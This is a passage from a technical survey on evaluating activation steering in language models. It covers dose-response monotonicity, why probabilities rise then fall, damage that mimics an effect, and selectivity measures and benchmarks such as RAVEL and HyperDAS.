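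A full curve also shows when an effect appears only at extreme strengths. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. With a multiplier of 8, the logit difference almost always shifted, but the completions were often incoherent or off topic. Someone who tested only that multiplier could report nearly universal success. The curve for a resistant prompt would stay almost flat at ordinary strengths and rise late. Such a curve is still monotone, but the late rise counts against the claim.

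Negative doses help to distinguish an edit that changes a concept from one that damages the model. If an edit only confuses the model, accuracy is likely to fall towards 50% whether the researcher adds v or subtracts it. The readout then moves in the same direction on both sides of zero, so the curve has a peak or a trough there. The curve would look monotone if the researcher tested only positive doses.

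However, an effect that reverses under negative doses is not enough, because a positive dose may weaken the concept it was meant to strengthen. Torop and colleagues studied directions in attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions. Some directions separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, yet adding them consistently made the model express the concept less. They found such "inverted" directions in three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B) and for five concepts. Steering an inverted head also made later heads respond as if the concept were absent, which they treat as a way to detect the inversion and not as its explanation. They used this response to decide which directions to flip in an established steering method, and results improved in 27 of 30 experiments.

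An inverted direction has a causal effect, and its curve may be smooth, but it contradicts the claim that adding the direction adds the concept. The researcher therefore has to choose the sign before she looks at the curve. For a difference of means, the sign is already set because v points from the singular average to the plural one. If she flips the sign after seeing the curve, she has changed her hypothesis and should test the new one on fresh sentences.

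### The average and the individual input

So far R(α) has been an average over inputs, and an average can rise steadily even when the response moves the wrong way on many of them. For example, if the logit difference rises by 1 per unit of dose on 80 out of 100 sentences and falls by 1.5 per unit on the other 20, the average still rises linearly, by 0.5 per unit.

In *Causality*, Judea Pearl defines an outcome Y as monotonic relative to a cause X if raising X does not lower Y in any possible circumstance. When both are yes-or-no variables, this means the cause never prevents the effect. A violation here would be a sentence for which the model prefers "are" without steering and "is" with it.

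In 1994 the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist used a related assumption to estimate the effects of treatments that people can refuse. For a lottery that offers places on a training course, the assumption is that winning changes attendance in the same direction for everyone whose attendance it changes. If winning encourages attendance, this means there are no "defiers", people who would attend only if they lost. If there were defiers, the lottery's overall effect on attendance would mix people it drew in with people it drove away.

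The assumption matters because averages don't determine the individual effects. If the model prefers "are" on 20% of sentences without steering and 60% with it, steering switched at least 40% of the sentences from "is" to "are". It may have switched as many as 60%, if it also switched the original 20% back to "is". An economist has to assume something about defiers because she cannot see what the same person would have done after losing the lottery, but a researcher can count them by running the same sentence at every dose.

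In 2024, Tan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a trait or attitude. For each question, they fitted a line to the logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope was negative for some questions in every set, and for almost half the questions in several sets. They called these questions "anti-steerable".

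The format of the answers partly explained why some inputs were easier to steer than others. Models were easier to steer towards the trait when the answer showing it was labelled "A" in some datasets, "B" in others, or when it was "yes" instead of "no". This bias appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the answers when they built the directions. It explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets and little in others.

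Braun later connected reversed inputs to the geometry of the activations, using 36 of the same sets and the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable when examples with and without the trait were well separated along the direction, and when the differences between paired examples pointed roughly the same way. Torop and colleagues' inverted directions are a different phenomenon, because they separate examples well but reverse the effect on average.

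In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) argue that the direction that strengthens a concept varies from one activation to another, so any fixed vector will be wrong for some inputs. As a first check, they moved each activation towards the centre of its nearest neighbours among examples of the target behaviour. With edits of the same size, this raised accuracy more than a fixed vector did for two easily steered traits, but a third trait, narcissism, still did not respond.

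Their results also show that average accuracy can rise substantially even when many inputs are not steerable. Steering Llama-2 towards an interest in science with a fixed vector raised accuracy from 48.2% to 78.4%, but they counted only 49.8% of inputs as steerable. Across seven traits, using a direction that adapts to the activation instead raised the steerable share from 53.5% to 82.2%. This supports their explanation, though the adaptive method also edits several layers at once, which may account for some of the gain.

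The linear prediction gives every sentence the same slope. Mild nonlinearity between the edit and the output can make slopes differ in size, but slopes that differ in sign are harder to reconcile with a single direction that carries the concept wherever it occurs. If the effect reverses on 45% of inputs, adding v may still raise the trait on average, but it is not true that adding v adds the trait whatever the input. Bigelow and colleagues' equation also predicts the same shift for every input, and it fitted averages better than it fitted the raw data.

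When averaged over several inputs, the logit difference and the two-answer probability can put the doses in different orders. Suppose a higher dose lowers one sentence's logit difference from 6 to 3 and raises another's from −0.5 to 1. The average logit difference falls from 2.75 to 2, while the average probability of "are" rises from 0.69 to 0.84. For a single input, as Tan and colleagues note, the two readouts always put the doses in the same order.

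### Testing for monotonicity

The dose needs to be measured relative to ordinary activations, because raw multipliers can differ greatly between models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, the best dose for one family of directions in Google's Gemma was 2,000, while in Alibaba's Qwen some conditions had already degraded when the dose reached 500.

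On the scale in Braun's thesis, the average example without the trait is at −1 and the average example with it is at +1. Adding α times the difference of means moves an activation by 2α on this scale. Tan and colleagues' largest dose, α = 1.5, would move the average example without the trait to +2 and the average example with it to +4, which may lie outside the range of ordinary sentences. The researcher should measure that range and mark it on her curve.

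The effect must be measured on something the model computes from the edited activation. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, varied steering strength to study how readily models take "some" to mean "not all". Varying strength is a good approach, but Cho edited activations after extracting them and then measured whether they had moved closer to the activation for "not all" or the one for "all". If the steering direction is the difference between those two activations, a stronger edit must shift the comparison towards "not all", by arithmetic alone. Cho used one direction for all items, so this shift was likely rather than certain, but a rising curve would still not be evidence about what the model does with the edit.

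Many researchers summarise the curve by fitting a straight line and reporting R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Torop and colleagues instead use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the doses with the order of the readouts and ignores the sizes of the steps. Neither number shows whether the curve ever reverses. Two invented curves, each with seven equally spaced doses, illustrate this.

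| Readouts, from lowest dose to highest | Does it ever fall? | R² | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4.5 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | No | 0.38 | 0.61 |

The curve that reverses scores far better than the monotone one on both R² and rank correlation. The monotone curve loses R² because it isn't straight, and rank correlation because it has ties. The rank correlation would also stay at 0.96 whether the last readout in the top row were 4.99 or 4.01, though a drop to 4.99 might be noise and a drop to 4.01 probably wouldn't be.

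Isotonic regression is a more direct way to answer the question. It finds the never-falling curve closest to the data by averaging neighbouring readouts wherever they are out of order. In the top row it replaces both 5 and 4.5 with 4.75, and it fits the bottom row exactly. The researcher can then check whether the remaining misfit is larger than expected from noise, for instance by repeating the fit on resampled sets of sentences.

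She should also compute a slope for each input and report the share that are negative. If the readout is a logit difference, repeated runs of the same sentence at the same dose give essentially the same value, so a negative slope is a real effect for that sentence. If a judge scores generated text, some slopes will be negative by chance, and she needs several samples per input to identify them.

A slope can mislead when the effect rises and then falls. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested multipliers from 1 to 20 and found that the expression of a persona rose at low multipliers, peaked and then declined. Most personas had negative slopes over the whole range, which alone would suggest that the directions suppressed the personas, although low multipliers had increased their expression.

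## When the response to strength is not monotone

A direction that carries its concept perfectly can still seem to fail the monotonicity condition. For example, a persona may grow stronger at low multipliers and fade at high ones. An intervention that only damages the model can also produce a curve that never reverses. The result depends heavily on what the researcher measures and how far she raises the multiplier.

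### Why a word's probability can rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied steering strength in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its vocabulary splits into separate groups, one per concept, and each context contains words from only one group. A word is more likely after a context from its own group than after any other context, and nothing else about the context matters. The model turns each context into a vector and multiplies that vector by the output weights, with no layers in between. They also assume the model is perfectly trained, so its probabilities match those in its data.

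In this model, steering with a difference of means adds αM to each word's logit. M is the word's slope. It equals the word's average log probability after contexts that express the concept, minus its average log probability after the contrasting contexts. The steered probability of a word z is

p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

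d/dα log p_α(z) = M(z) − M̄(α)

Here M̄(α) is the average slope of all the words, weighted by their steered probabilities. A word gains probability only while its own slope is above this average. The average rises with α because steering moves probability towards the words with the largest slopes. A word with a middling slope therefore gains probability until the average exceeds its slope, and then loses it.

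Suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary completes "I feel ___" while a researcher steers it towards joy. The logits for "okay", "happy" and "ecstatic" start at 4, 3 and 0, and increase by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of steering strength.

| Dose | Logits | "okay" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 3, 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
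| 2 | 4, 5, 4 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4, 7, 8 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.71 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at dose 2, where the average slope reaches 1, the slope of "happy". By dose 4 the probability is back where it started, even though the logit has risen by 4, because "ecstatic" has overtaken "happy". Tracking only "happy" would therefore suggest that the effect reverses, when the combined probability of the two joy words rises steadily from 0.28 to 0.99.

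Logit differences don't settle the matter either, because whether they rise or fall depends on which words are compared. "Happy" minus "okay" goes from −1 to 1 to 3, while "happy" minus "ecstatic" goes from 3 to 1 to −1. In the subject-verb example, "are" might lose probability to "were", which is also plural, so a fall in "are" alone would not count against a plural direction. Comparing "are" with "is" avoids this problem, as long as she can justify choosing both words in advance. A longer list of words needs the same justification, because if she chooses it after seeing which words rose, their total is bound to rise.

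By the general theorem, each word's probability has exactly one peak as the dose increases, except that words with the largest slope always gain probability and those with the smallest always lose it. Words outside the target concept peak at lower doses than words inside it. Where each peak falls also depends on the context, so no single dose is best for every prompt.

For the concept as a whole, let F be the total probability of its words. Then

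dF/dα = F(1 − F)(M̄_in − M̄_out)

where M̄_in and M̄_out are the average slopes of the words inside and outside the concept. In the simplified model, every word in the target concept has a positive slope and every other word has a slope of zero or less. The difference in brackets is therefore always positive, and F rises at every dose along a roughly S-shaped curve.

This guarantee depends on the separation of slopes, which may not hold in a real model. Suppose the three-word model also had a comma with a starting logit of −6 and a slope of 3. At dose 0, the comma's probability would be about 0.003%, too small to notice. At dose 8, it would be 88%, and the combined probability of the joy words would have fallen to 12%, from 90% at dose 4. The direction would still raise the probability of every joy word relative to "okay".

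### Curves from real models

In a real transformer, the rescaling of the final vector determines what happens at very large doses. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream. Later layers can't cancel it, because they also rescale their inputs and so can add only a limited amount. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach those the model would compute from the rescaled v alone. These limiting logits don't depend on the prompt, so a heavily steered model predicts the same next word for every prompt.

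They tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. For each test they tracked the eight words most probable at a dose of 200. As the dose increased, the probabilities of most of these words rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. When they steered at middle or late layers, the top words mostly fitted the concept ("happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy), which suggests that concept words were often losing probability to each other, as in the example.

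They measured the whole concept by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every dose and asking another model whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions especially in early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. In some cases, much as with the comma above, punctuation became the most probable next token and the text degenerated.

One irregular curve came from how the judge scored the outputs. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the judge's score for evil rose early, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" in the early completions as evil, and telling it that sadness and gloomy imagery did not count removed most of the early rise. A researcher who sees a dip should therefore read the outputs on both sides of it before concluding that the steering direction is at fault.

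Their original judge accepted any word connected to the concept, even in text that made no sense. Studies with more demanding readouts find a clearer departure from monotonicity. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment as *What Can We Actually Steer?*. Persona expression rose, peaked and then declined as steering strength increased. GPT-4.1 scored answers from Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours, with a separate rubric for each. It also scored them for coherence and relevance, which fell throughout and approached zero. Broken text probably scores low on a rubric for a recognisable trait, which would explain much of the difference from the S-shaped curves.

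The multiplier at which trait scores peaked also depended on how well Bas and Novak had estimated the direction. For a vegan persona, scores peaked at low multipliers when the direction was built from few examples, but kept improving at higher multipliers when it was built from more. An early peak may therefore reflect a noisy estimate of a good direction.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts, and had a judge sort them into three outcomes. A response was under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if it failed to answer the prompt coherently, and successful if it expressed the concept and answered the prompt coherently. As steering strength increased, the share of under-steered responses fell steadily and the share of over-steered ones rose steadily,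 while the share of successful ones rose and then fell.

Success is defined as what remains after subtracting the two kinds of failure, so it can rise and then fall even when both failure rates are monotone. If under-steering falls from 90% to 50% to 10% while over-steering rises from 0% to 20% to 80%, success goes from 10% to 30% to 10%. The eventual fall matters to someone who wants a usable chatbot, but it isn't evidence that the direction stops strengthening the concept at high doses.

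Fan and colleagues' successes were also rare, at 11–23% of responses depending on the model and method. The range of doses between under-steering and over-steering was narrow for some concepts and wide for others. The same nominal dose could be far too weak for one method and far too strong for another. On two of the models, directions taken from a probe needed multipliers about 20 times as large as differences of means did. An average over many concepts can therefore have a broad, gentle hump even if few of the individual curves do.

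### Bends that come from the model's internal geometry

Strict judges and competition between words both act on the output. A curve can also bend because of what the edit does to the activations.

The simplest cause is that a large dose pushes the activation outside its natural range. Later layers learned from activations that ordinary text produces, so their response to a coordinate of +10 may be a poor guide to their response to +2. The size of the edit does not reliably predict when this becomes harmful. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen 3.5 model acting as a tool-using agent. One edit about 13 times the typical activation size left the output coherent in 74% of tasks, while another about 10 times the typical size stopped the model from using its tools at all. The size a model can tolerate evidently depends on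 the direction of the edit.

A second possibility is that the model represents the concept along a curve. For example, a model might place the seven days of the week evenly around a circle and read off the day from the angle. The difference between Wednesday and Monday is then a straight vector across the circle. Adding it once to Monday gives Wednesday. Adding it three times moves the activation about four radii from the circle's center, to an angle closer to Thursday's. The probability of Wednesday would rise and then fall as the strength increased, even though the model does use the circle to represent days.

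Raval, Song and colleagues argue in *Curveball Steering* (2026) that such curvature is common. Their method maps activations into a space where a curved path becomes straighter, steers them there, and maps the result back. It also keeps whatever part of the activation the mapping did not capture. On artificial data lying on spheres, the method's advantage over straight steering grew with the curvature. It also outperformed straight steering on several behaviours in two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

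Their direct evidence for curvature is less convincing. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations and then reconstruct them, and compared two distances between pairs of activations, one along the learned surface and one in a straight line. The ratio of the two was often far from 1, which they took as evidence against a linear geometry. However, they measured the straight line in the autoencoder's compressed coordinates. An autoencoder that shrank a flat space tenfold would give a ratio of 10 with no curvature. The better steering results are stronger support, though a more flexible method might also steer better for other reasons.

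If the path is curved, the researcher can still test monotonicity by measuring the dose as distance along the path. She should fit the path on separate data, because a flexible enough path can make almost any response look monotone.

Finally, the rest of the model may counteract the edit. Backup components can do this within a single forward pass, and a model that generates text can also react to what it has already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by describing standing and sitting, said that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation with the steering still on.

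These recoveries were most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering gave the model little to correct and strong steering left it unable to correct anything. The off-topic content of the final answer could therefore rise, dip and rise again as steering gets stronger. The dip would be small, because even when McKenzie and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction, only 3.8% of responses recovered. The four smaller models they tested recovered less than 1% of the time.

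They also looked for the source of the recoveries with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not reduce the rate of attempted corrections. Much of the effect came from the text itself, since an unsteered model also corrected itself when given an off-topic opening. A readout taken at the next word would miss this kind of recovery.

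### Damage that looks like a dose response

A steady rise can be just as misleading as a bend. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived how steering affects cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. For small doses in the simplified model, the increase is approximately

½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of the words' slopes, averaged over contexts. A variance can't be negative, so steering in either direction makes the model worse, and doubling a small dose roughly quadruples the damage. All eleven real models showed the same U-shape around zero on a million tokens of web text, although the damage levelled off at large doses.

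General damage therefore grows smoothly with the dose, and any readout that worsens with the model also worsens smoothly. For example, in Yap's experiments the agent could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap steered it towards autonomy and measured autonomy partly by whether it avoided asking questions. The table gives averages over 50 tasks at each dose.

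| Dose | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Tasks with no tool call at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Questions to the user fall with the dose and then stay at zero, apart from a small early rise that could be chance. The other columns show that at dose 5 the model has stopped doing anything, though judged by questions alone it would seem to have become completely autonomous. Yap noticed this because he also counted the other tool calls, which rise and then collapse. For two of his five directions, those meant to control persistence and attitude to risk, he found only suppression, with fewer questions and no reliable increase in other actions. This is one model and one set of tasks, but the same mistake is possible wherever the readout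 is a decrease in something, such as refusals or false statements.

Whether a response is monotone can also depend on the statistic used to measure it. With Yap's direction for eagerness to use tools, the average number of tool calls other than questions rose from 0.30 at dose 0 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00 at doses 1, 2 and 3. But the standardised effect, which divides the change by the spread between tasks, rose from 0.32 at dose 1 to 0.63 at dose 2, then fell to 0.39 at dose 3. The model made a great many web searches at dose 3, and the spread between tasks presumably grew faster than the average.

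Discarding broken outputs can hide a fall in the response. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) steered simulated people towards gratitude or a feeling of lacking control, then used a questionnaire to check whether the steering had produced the feeling. The answers moved steadily with the dose in both cases. But at the highest dose, only 72% of the gratitude responses and 77% of the lack-of-control responses were still readable, and the reported effect at that dose covers only those. If the unreadable 28% of gratitude responses had shown no gratitude, the effect over all responses would have been about 72% of the reported one, which could be enough to turn the rise at the highest dose into a fall.

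Mechanistic Validity tries to exclude general damage with *Criterion E2*, which requires a threshold, below which the effect is negligible, and a plateau, where it stops growing. The argument is that a real mechanism saturates, whereas general disruption keeps making everything worse. But any nonzero steering vector, even a random one, reaches the large-dose limit, so a plateau may mean only that the model has stopped responding to the prompt. Yap's count of questions has both a threshold and a plateau, and the plateau is the point of collapse. A threshold isn't necessary either, because steering the last vector of a perfectly linear model changes the logit difference even at the smallest dose. The criterion's advice to measure both target and off-target effects at every dose is much more useful.

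### Installing natural values instead of choosing a dose

Many of these problems come from large intervention strengths, so a researcher might prefer an interchange intervention, which has no strength to set and always keeps the edited coordinate within its natural range. She can't search for a multiplier that happens to work, and she doesn't have to explain a response at +10. This is a considerable advantage if her claim is about how the model normally chooses its verbs.

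In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used a related idea to restore honesty and compassion in models instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. They compared ordinary steering, which adds the same vector at every position, with two methods that edit only the activations on the wrong side of a boundary. One method moves the activation to a target value taken from honest or compassionate responses, and the other reflects it across the boundary.

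In the subject-number example, with the boundary at 0, ordinary steering at α = 1 adds 4 to every activation. It moves a singular activation from −2 to +2, but it also moves a plural activation from +1.7 to +5.7. The target method can move the first to +2 and leave the second unchanged. The mirror method would do the same here, but it would move an activation at −0.3 only to +0.3.

All three methods recovered much of the lost honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B and kept single answers coherent at suitable layers. Ordinary steering did the most harm to general capabilities and produced more repetitive text in long conversations. This supports the view that unnecessarily large edits cause much of steering's damage. The comparison doesn't show that natural activation values are why the new methods do less harm, because those methods also leave many activations unchanged.

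Both new methods still have a coefficient that sets how far to move the activation. Herbster and colleagues chose the coefficient and layer that gave the strongest trait at an acceptable level of coherence. With a large enough coefficient, either method can push the activation beyond its natural range.

Setting one coordinate to a natural value also doesn't guarantee a natural activation. If a researcher changes the subject to plural in the model's representation of "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", the embedded verb "admires" still marks the subject as singular. No grammatical sentence would produce that combination, even though each part is common.

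Natural values vary, so the researcher can use them and still get the evidence that a dose-response curve provides. She can copy coordinates of −2, −1, +1 and +2 from different source sentences and plot the effect against them. This works best for a concept that comes in degrees, such as birth year. With grammatical number, the differences among plural sentences may be noise that doesn't affect the model's output, so a flat stretch there would not be an objection. If she finds no natural sentences near 0, she can steer to that point, but she should mark it as artificial.

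### What monotonicity can still require

The monotonicity test should apply only to a readout and a range of edits that the researcher chooses before increasing the steering strength. The readout should cover the whole concept, and the edits should keep the coordinate within the values it naturally takes. Within that range, the effect should not reverse by more than noise can explain. The researcher should also include broken outputs in the results and measure damage at each strength, so that a collapsing model isn't mistaken for a strongly steered one.

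A reversal beyond the natural range is then only weak evidence against her claim, and a rise that begins only beyond that range is weak evidence for it. Someone who just wants to control the model may accept doses outside the natural range if they stay within the usable range.

A reversal within the natural range is more serious, but the researcher can still test possible explanations for it. If probability moved to another word from the same concept, the concept's total probability should keep rising. If the representation is curved, the effect should keep growing along a path fitted to other data. If the judge caused the dip, it should disappear when a better judge scores fresh outputs. If none of these checks restores monotonicity, the researcher should give up the claim that adding more of the direction adds more of the concept.

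## Specificity of outcome: what else the intervention changes

A steadily rising dose-response curve shows that the plural direction makes "are" more likely, but not what else the direction does. It might also make the object of the sentence plural, shift the sentence into the past tense or lower the model's score on a history quiz. If it does all of these, "plural" is a poor description of what the intervention changed.

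These outcomes are one half of specificity. The other half, the comparison with control directions, is a separate test.

### The selectivity ratio and the choice of comparison

The selectivity ratio compares an edit's on-target effect, the change in the target concept's readout, with its off-target effect at the same dose:

selectivity ratio = |on-target effect| / |off-target effect|

Suppose steering raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" by 4. At the same dose, it shifts the model's preference between a singular and a plural object by 1, and its preference between two answers to a history question by 0.05. The same edit then has a selectivity ratio of 4 if the researcher uses the object for comparison and 80 if she uses the history question.

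The history question is an easy test to pass, because an edit has to do a lot of general damage before it changes answers about history. Passing it still rules out what *Criterion I3 — Specificity*, another page of Mechanistic Validity's catalogue, calls a "hub", a component that so many computations pass through that removing it degrades almost everything. An unrelated task won't expose a direction that carries the number of every noun in the sentence, so she also needs to check the object's number. The page compares subject and object in its own example, where an interchange intervention changes the output as predicted in 48% of cases for subject number and 4% for object number.

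The page also recommends that researchers report both scores along with their ratio. This is sensible because a ratio of 12 can come from 48% against 4%, or from 1.2% against 0.1%, where the intervention hardly changed anything. When the off-target effect is close to zero, a little noise in it can also change the ratio greatly.

The ratio depends on the dose too. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, a small dose α raises cross-entropy roughly in proportion to α² and a logit difference in proportion to α. The ratio of the logit difference to the rise in cross-entropy is then roughly proportional to 1/α, so halving the dose would roughly double it. A fair comparison of two edits therefore uses doses that give them the same on-target effect.

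### Side effects and consequences

An edit that faithfully changes grammatical number should also change some other outputs, such as "itself" to "themselves". If it doesn't, that counts against the researcher's claim, just as an unrelated side effect does.

Before running the experiment, the researcher has to write down which changes the concept implies and which it rules out. If she decides afterwards, she can claim that the concept implies any inconvenient change.

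Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers. They generated pictures in 18 invented classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of outline, so they knew which concepts every class contained. They then removed a single concept from the model's representation of a picture. One test required that a probe could no longer detect that concept but could still detect the other two. Another required that classification accuracy fall to chance if the picture's class contained the concept, and otherwise stay the same. A drop in accuracy could therefore count for or against the edit, depending on the class. The models passed the probe test, but the results on behaviour left important questions about causality open.

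Concepts in language rarely come with such a clear list. English grammar supplies most of the list for grammatical number, but for politeness or honesty the researcher has to make debatable choices, and should at least make them public before seeing the results.

### Completeness and selectivity in BERT

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested edits to subject number in BERT using sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". Their non-target property was the number of the other noun, "keys". This comparison is demanding because the non-target property is the same grammatical property of a nearby word.

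They edited BERT's vector at the blank, then examined it with validation probes, classifiers trained separately from the ones used to make the edits. In the validation probes' training data, they made the grammatical number of one noun independent of the other's. Otherwise the probe for "keys" might have relied partly on "boy" and registered a side effect where there was none.

For edits that write in the opposite number, the two scores are

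completeness = 1 − δ(after, intended)

selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before) / m

The first compares the probe's output for the target property with the intended output, and the second compares its output for the non-target property before and after the edit. Because there are only two possible values, the distance δ is the difference in the probability of "plural". Dividing by m, the largest possible change from the starting point, keeps selectivity between 0 and 1.

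Suppose an edit is meant to make "boy" plural, and afterwards the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.95, so completeness is 0.95. The edit also lowers the probability that "keys" is plural from 0.9 to 0.6. That is a change of 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which here is 0.78. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0.

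The table shows four of their six methods in BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable strength.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Writes in the other number, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Writes in the other number, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes number, linearly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number, linearly | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

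AlterRep, which resembles Hao and Linzen's edit, did best, but no method was both complete and highly selective. Within each method, stronger edits were generally more complete and less selective. Nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable only in the last three layers.

Some of the side effects may come from the data used to train the edits. Canby and colleagues chose to leave the correlations in that data, because researchers often can't remove them. In their test sentences, which come from the same source, the second noun was plural roughly twice as often when the subject was plural as when it was singular. A direction learned from such data is likely to encode a little information about whether each noun is singular or plural.

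The low completeness of the two removal methods is harder to interpret. English has no sentences whose subject lacks a number, so the validation probes were not trained on vectors like the ones these methods produce. Canby and colleagues think the problem lies in the idea of removing a concept rather than in these particular methods, but it may equally lie in the probes.

The nonlinear methods could disrupt BERT's verbs as much as AlterRep did, but only at strengths where their selectivity had fallen further. Two edits can therefore affect the verb equally but differ greatly in what else they change, which measuring the verb alone would miss.

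Probes detect information whether or not the model uses it, so low selectivity shows that information about "keys" changed at the blank, but it doesn't show that the model began to treat "keys" differently. Probes also detect only the properties they were trained to detect, so a test with one non-target property would miss a change in tense.

### Causing a change and isolating it

The benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the model's answers instead. To test a supposed "country" feature, the researchers ran Llama2-7B on a prompt about Paris and replaced the feature's value with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Japan" if the Paris prompt asks for the country, but still answer "French" if it asks for the language. The Cause score is the share of trials asking for the target attribute, here country, in which the answer changes as intended.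 The Iso score, short for isolation, is the share of trials asking for another attribute in which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of Cause and Iso.

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The table gives percentages for six attributes of cities, tested on cities that were not in the methods' training data. The last column is a harmonic mean of the kind Canby and colleagues use, and is not among the published scores.

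| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 36.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| MDAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 69.8 |

DAS (distributed alignment search) learns a subspace by adjusting it until interchange interventions change the target attribute. MDAS, the multi-task version, adds a training penalty for changing other attributes. For the country attribute, the penalty raised Iso from 30.1 to 82.7 and lowered Cause from 83.8 to 65.6. Intervening on the subspace DAS found changed the country but usually also changed other facts about the city.

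The plain average of Cause and Iso is too high for edits that change little. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on Cause and nearly 100 on Iso, for an average close to 50, and the sparse autoencoder's average was only slightly higher, at 52.8. On verbs, MDAS scored 90.2 on Iso but only 8.8 on Cause, so its average of 49.5 mostly reflects how little it changed.

RAVEL also treats every other attribute as something to preserve, so it does not distinguish an edit's side effects from its consequences. It is fair to require that an edit to a city's country leave its latitude alone, since a city can change country without moving, as Strasbourg has several times. But a city's country entails its continent, as Huang and colleagues note, and an edit that moves Paris to Japan still scores better on Iso if the model continues to place Paris in Europe.

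A faithful edit to the country should also change the continent if the model derives the continent from the country after the point of the edit, but not if it stores the two facts separately. A high Iso score for this pair is therefore evidence that the model stores them separately, or at least can produce the continent without deriving it from the country. It isn't evidence that an edit that changed both was faulty.

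Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) have since raised these scores in *HyperDAS* by training a second network to choose both the token positions to edit and the subspace. On Llama3-8B, their method averaged 84.7 across the five kinds of entity, against 76.0 for MDAS. For cities, Cause rose from 55.8 to 70.8 and Iso from 77.9 to 93.9. Both scores can improve together, which suggests that some of the trade-off comes from editing poorly chosen positions or subspaces.

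Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful method may write new information into the model instead of finding what is already there. For city names three tokens long, their best version usually read an attribute from the last token and wrote it to the second-last. If the model keeps the attribute in one place, the method should read from and write to the same token. A version designed to treat reading and writing alike averaged only 76.9, mainly because it did much worse on verbs.

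Similar methods do well on other benchmarks. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS located concepts best and that sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. *SAEBench* (2025), which adapts RAVEL to sparse autoencoders, reports a Disentangle score of 0.87 for a supervised method that it uses as a ceiling. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought substantial further gains in a later competition built on MIB. These methods are also more flexible, so the worry about writing in new information is greater for them. The scores come from different models and prompts, so they shouldn't be read as a single trend.

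### Side effects of steering

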